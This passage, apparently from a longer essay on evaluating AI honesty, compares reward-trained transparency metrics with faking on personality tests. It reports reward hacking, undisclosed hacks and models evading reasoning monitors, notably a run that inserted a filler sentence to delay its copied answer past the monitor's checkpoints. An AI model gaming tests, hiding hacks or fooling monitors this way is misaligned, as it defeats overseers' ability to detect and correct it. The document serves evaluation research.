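This check can't show whether the other 20 points come from honesty or presentation, since the reward could have produced either. It also requires several runs with the reward and several without it, because two runs with the same settings can turn out very differently. Even if three runs with the reward all scored higher than three without it, a split that clean, in either direction, would happen by chance 10% of the time. With four of each, it would happen about 3% of the time.

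### A held-out measure of a different kind

The developer then needs a measure that training didn't reward. New questions of the same type aren't enough, for the same reason that MASK's private questions can't expose a model that dodges. A developer who trained on a hint test might instead compare the model's reports on its work with logs of what it did.

Vidotto and colleagues made a similar comparison in their alexithymia experiment by scoring each student separately on the overt and covert items. More than half of the students whose job description called for emotional detachment had a significantly larger gap between the two scores than the other students did. A large gap between a trained metric and a less obvious measure of the same property is likewise a warning sign.

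A held-out measure can also mislead a developer who misunderstands what it detects. Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, tested two detectors on the same 720 replies. Half came from models whose prompts encouraged a bad habit, such as flattering the user, but only 61% of those replies showed the habit. A small auditing model better identified which replies came from such prompts, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.72 for a large judge model. The judge better identified which replies showed the habit (0.81 against 0.69). When the judge gave a confidence score instead of a yes or no, it at least matched the auditing model on both tasks, but the size of its lead still differed greatly between them. The judge's advantage in recognising the habit may be partly due to the labels, because another judge model had decided which replies showed it.

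Suppose a model learns to stay honest even when a prompt encourages it to lie. A detector that picks up traces of the prompt rather than dishonesty would still flag the model's replies, and the developer would wrongly conclude that nothing had improved. It is therefore worth first trying a held-out measure on two models known to differ in honesty, such as the starting model and a copy deliberately trained to conceal things. If both get similar scores, an unchanged score after training is little evidence that the model's honesty stayed the same.

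### Tasks where the truth is known

Some tasks reveal misbehaviour regardless of what the model writes about it, such as the impossible coding problems that a model can pass only by tampering. Evaluators can use them to measure both how often the model misbehaves and how often it discloses doing so.

These tasks cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to set up, and a model that recognises them may behave better than usual. A clean result also proves less than it seems to. If a model commits no silent hacks in 300 independent trials, the highest rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence is the p that satisfies

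(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 1%. At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day would hack silently 10,000 times a day. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If a model handles each problem the same way every time, ten attempts at each of 30 problems give the developer little more information than 30 trials would, and 30 trials without an undisclosed hack are still consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. The 1% is also a share of all trials, not of hacks. If the model hacked in 20 of the 300 trials and disclosed it every time, the true share of its hacks that go undisclosed could still be as high as 14%.

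### When a monitor reads zero

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows why a developer needs such tasks even when a monitor finds nothing. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short programming problems, each with one test the model could see and two it couldn't. The model was rewarded for passing the visible test, so it could cheat by writing a program that just returned the answer that test expected.

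Two of the monitors measured how early the model settled on its final answer. Each cut off the reasoning partway, made the model answer immediately, and checked whether this matched the answer it eventually gave. One did this at five points in the reasoning, and the other only once, a quarter of the way through. A model that copies the expected answer doesn't need to reason first, so it should settle early. On attempts from an earlier run, both monitors were moderately good at distinguishing hacks from correct programs (AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73). During training, the model lost reward whenever it settled earlier than its average for the same problem.

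Zhou and Tao sorted the final attempts into four categories. An attempt was correct if it passed every test, a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, and a failure of ability if it was a proper program that failed the visible test. The fourth category, for unreadable or badly formatted attempts, stayed empty. The table shows the results of 128 attempts from each run.

| Monitor and run | Median monitor score | Correct | Hack | Failure of ability |
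|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts, run 1 | 0 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Five cuts, run 2 | 0 | 1% | 94% | 5% |
| Five cuts, run 3 | 0 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| One cut, run 1 | 0 | 1% | 93% | 6% |
| One cut, run 2 | 0 | 30% | 13% | 56% |
| One cut, run 3 | 0 | 34% | 9% | 56% |

All six runs looked equally successful to anyone watching only the monitors. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seed, yet some hacked in about 10% of attempts and others in about 90%. In the second run with five cuts, every attempt began with a filler sentence about carefully reading the tests, which delayed the copied answer until after the monitor had made its cuts.

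A third monitor, a classifier that read activations, failed for a simpler reason. Zhou and Tao had checked that it worked at the end of the program, but during training they applied it at a later point, after an added exchange in which the model said it had responded truthfully. Its score there was about one in a billion from the first step, so it barely affected training, and the model hacked at least 95% of the time in all three runs. If a monitor's score is near zero before the model has had time to learn anything, the monitor is probably broken.

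The experiment shows that models that score zero can behave very differently, but three runs per monitor are too few to show how often a model that scores zero is hacking. The penalty also made zero unusually easy to reach, because it pushed the model to settle later than average without setting a target.

### Retesting after further training

One of the runs with five cuts didn't begin hacking almost constantly until step 96 of 120. A developer who had stopped at step 90 would have counted it among the better runs, and the three better runs might also have begun hacking this often after step 120. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, the preparation that looked best before reinforcement learning turned out to be the worst afterward. Good results therefore need retesting after more training, preferably on tasks where hacking is rewarded, since those give the model a reason to hide it.

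Retesting shows whether an improvement lasts, but not whether the model became more honest. A habit of mentioning every hint can last as long as nothing penalises it, and further training can reduce real honesty. Comparing which scores fall helps tell the two apart. If the trained metric loses 25 points of its 30-point gain while the held-out measure keeps its whole gain, most of the lost improvement was probably in presentation rather than honesty.

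### An invented case

Suppose training raises a transparency metric from 50 to 80 and a held-out measure from 60 to 65. On tasks where the developer knows the truth, the model hacks in 20% of runs and discloses half of those hacks, the same rates as before training. In a comparison run without the transparency reward, all of these measures stay at their starting values.

The most likely explanation is learned impression management, perhaps with a little added honesty. To judge how much honesty was added, the developer needs to know how scores on the two measures relate. Suppose that among older models not trained on either measure, a 30-point difference on the measure now used in training usually came with a 20-point difference on the held-out measure. The held-out score has then risen by only a quarter of what a real improvement would produce.

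Changing one number at a time changes the conclusion.

| Change to the case | New conclusion |
|---|---|
| The held-out measure rises 20 points | The model has probably become more open in general, but not about these hacks |
| The held-out measure falls 5 points | Presentation may be crowding out honesty |
| The trained metric rises only 7 points | The two measures roughly agree, so there is a small improvement and little sign of impression management |
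| The held-out measure also rises 5 points in the comparison run | Ordinary training explains the 5 points, and the reward raised only the trained metric |
| The model discloses 90% of its hacks | It is much more transparent about hacking but behaves no better |
| The model hacks in 5% of runs | It behaves better but is no more open when it does hack |

The last two changes reduce silent hacks by almost the same amount, from 10% of runs to 2% and 2.5%. A developer who counted only silent hacks could not tell whether the model was disclosing more of its hacks or committing fewer.

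Small samples could also change the conclusion. If the old and new models each answered a separate set of 400 held-out questions, the 95% interval for the 5-point rise would run from about −2 to 12. With 300 known-truth runs per model, a hacking rate measured at 20% for both models could have changed by about 6 points in either direction.

### Forced-choice questions

Psychologists have also tried to make tests harder to fake, for example by using forced choice, the paired-statement format that Okada and colleagues used. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies that gave matched tests in both formats. Faking raised scores by d = 0.41 on the forced-choice tests and 0.75 on the ordinary ones. For the traits that mattered most in the situation, the increases were 0.61 and 0.99, respectively.

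Part of the benefit of forced-choice tests may come from shifting faking among traits. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), another meta-analysis, found that scores on these tests rose by only 0.06 on average, but rose more on traits relevant to the job. An average of 0.06 could mean almost no faking, or that people raised one trait by 0.6 and lowered four others by 0.075 each.

Some forced-choice tests make such trade-offs unavoidable because each person's scores add up to the same total. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) found that faking raised conscientiousness scores by 1.27 on these tests, but by only 0.49 on tests that tie the scores together more loosely. The increase was also smaller among real applicants than in experiments.

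The format works because neither answer in a pair is obviously better. Rewarding a model for its score removes that condition, because one answer then earns more reward and the model can learn to choose it, however similar the statements look. The format should be harder to game if the right answer varies from case to case. For example, a developer could plant two hints, establish which one changes the model's answer, and ask the model which one it was. If each hint is responsible equally often, a model that always names the same one will be right only half the time.

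### Warnings and fake lie detectors

Employers can warn applicants that the test will catch faking. Vidotto and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which warnings reduced faking by an average of 30%, but individual results vary widely. Kluger and Colella (1993), in *Beyond the Mean Bias*, randomly warned 214 of 429 applicants for a nurse's assistant job. The warning made average answers less extreme on items whose purpose was obvious, but did not change the averages for less obvious items. Feeney, Goffin and Beshai (2023), in *Applicant faking warnings*, tested several warnings on 534 people who believed a customer service job was real. Those who wanted the job gave more flattering answers than they did later, when they knew it was fictitious, and none of the warnings reduced this faking.

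Lower scores after a warning don't prove that people are faking less. *Warning Against Faking* (Su, 2016) found in three studies that reduced motivation and less self-reported exaggeration did not fully explain why warnings changed scores. Some honest people may tone down true answers to avoid suspicion. *Combatting lying on personality tests with interactive warnings* (NeoAcademic, 2012) describes a retailer's warning that appeared only if an applicant's first page of answers was blatantly extreme. An applicant could therefore comply by switching from the most flattering answer to the second most flattering.

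A warning is even less likely to work on a model in training, because the model's rewards show whether the warning is true. Lying earns as much reward as before unless the developer penalises the lies that the warning mentions. If the developer does, the outcome depends mainly on how many lies the detector catches, as it did in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

The bogus pipeline is a more elaborate bluff, in which researchers convince people that a machine can tell when they are lying. In one version, an experimenter tapes sensors to a participant's cheek and wrist and pretends to calibrate them. *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) pooled 31 studies and found a significant shift towards truthful answers. The effect was larger when participants had to guess what the machine would show. *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity* (Aguinis,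 Pierce and Quigley) found that the procedure led more people to say they smoked frequently.

These studies are fairly good evidence that the bogus pipeline reduces faking rather than shifting it elsewhere, since people admit things that make them look worse. More recent results are less clear. In *Unraveling honest responding*, Zaal, Ongena and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments from 2017 to 2021 and found only three that used the bogus pipeline. It clearly worked in one and had mixed results in the other two.

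Training would defeat this bluff as well. A model that tells thousands of lies without losing reward learns to answer as if the machine did not exist. It might still work as a one-off test of a model that has never trained against it, though a model familiar with the published research could recognise the bluff.

Zaal and colleagues found that face-saving questions worked more reliably. These make it easier to admit something, for instance by first mentioning that some people kept seeing friends during a lockdown, or by offering "only when necessary" as an answer. They reduced socially desirable answers in all 18 experiments that tried them, although 12 came from one paper. Confession training is the closest equivalent for models, because it lowers the penalty for admitting something instead of threatening to expose lies. Unlike a bluff, it doesn't depend on the model holding a false belief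 that the rewards would correct.

### Indicators inside ordinary tasks

Some checks for faking use results that an examiner collects anyway. In *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery*, Becke, Tucha and colleagues (2023) gave the same eight tests to 57 adults with ADHD, 60 people without it, and 151 students pretending to have it. The tests produced 21 measures, such as reaction times and missed targets. For each measure, the researchers set a cutoff that at least 90% of the adults with ADHD passed.

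The cutoffs caught between 0% and 64.9% of the simulators. The best ones came from tests of attention, while a test of switching between tasks was useless. A rule that flagged anyone with five or more suspicious results caught 58.9% of simulators and flagged fewer than 10% of patients. The best single measure caught slightly more simulators, but it was the best of 21 on the same data, so it would probably do worse on new people.

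Becke and colleagues coached some of their simulators but reported results for all of them together, so the study can't show whether embedded indicators resist coaching. It does suggest that people who fake do badly on the tasks where they expect patients to do badly, so a check on a single kind of task could miss them.

A developer could build similar indicators into a model's everyday work, where the model would be less likely to recognise a test. Examples include hidden tests in ordinary coding jobs and automatic comparisons between the model's reports and its logs. These indicators can detect evasive behaviour but cannot reduce it. If the developer also rewards the model for passing them, the model may instead be evasive on tasks that lack them.

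### How a held-out measure wears out

A held-out measure loses its independence when developers use it to choose models. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that are all equally honest, and their held-out scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The best version will score about 4.7 points above the average. In the invented case, the 5-point rise would be almost no evidence that the model had become more honest if the developer had picked that version out of 20 for its held-out score.

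Testing the highest-scoring of the 20 versions on fresh questions corrects for luck, but not for skill at presentation. If honesty and presentation vary equally and independently across the versions and count equally towards the score, half of the winner's advantage will come from presentation. The winner will have the same advantage on fresh questions of the same type. If the developer builds the next 20 versions from the winner and chooses again, both honesty and skill at presentation can keep increasing.

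Choosing a model version by its score on a measure makes the measure less reliable, but more slowly than training on it does. Picking one version out of 20 provides at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about what scores well, while training can use a score for every attempt. Zhou and Tao avoided choosing by results and reported every run at step 120. They did repeat one run that had collapsed into useless answers, and they disclosed this.

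Developers can keep measures useful for longer by rotating them. They might use one measure to choose among versions of a model and another only to evaluate the final choice, then replace the second as soon as its result affects what they build next. Rotation makes progress harder to track, because a score of 70 on this year's measure may not mean the same as 70 on last year's. Running both measures on some of the same models would allow a rough conversion. Rotation also requires new measures with different weaknesses, which are much harder to produce than new questions.

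An outside organisation could also keep the questions secret and tell the developer only whether a model passed. This would keep the questions out of training data and give the developer little information to use in selecting models. But other researchers can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. The wide gap between Young's two scoring methods might have gone unnoticed in a secret test. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring method and old questions while letting independent auditors inspect the current ones, though publishing the method still tells developers what kind of answer scores well.
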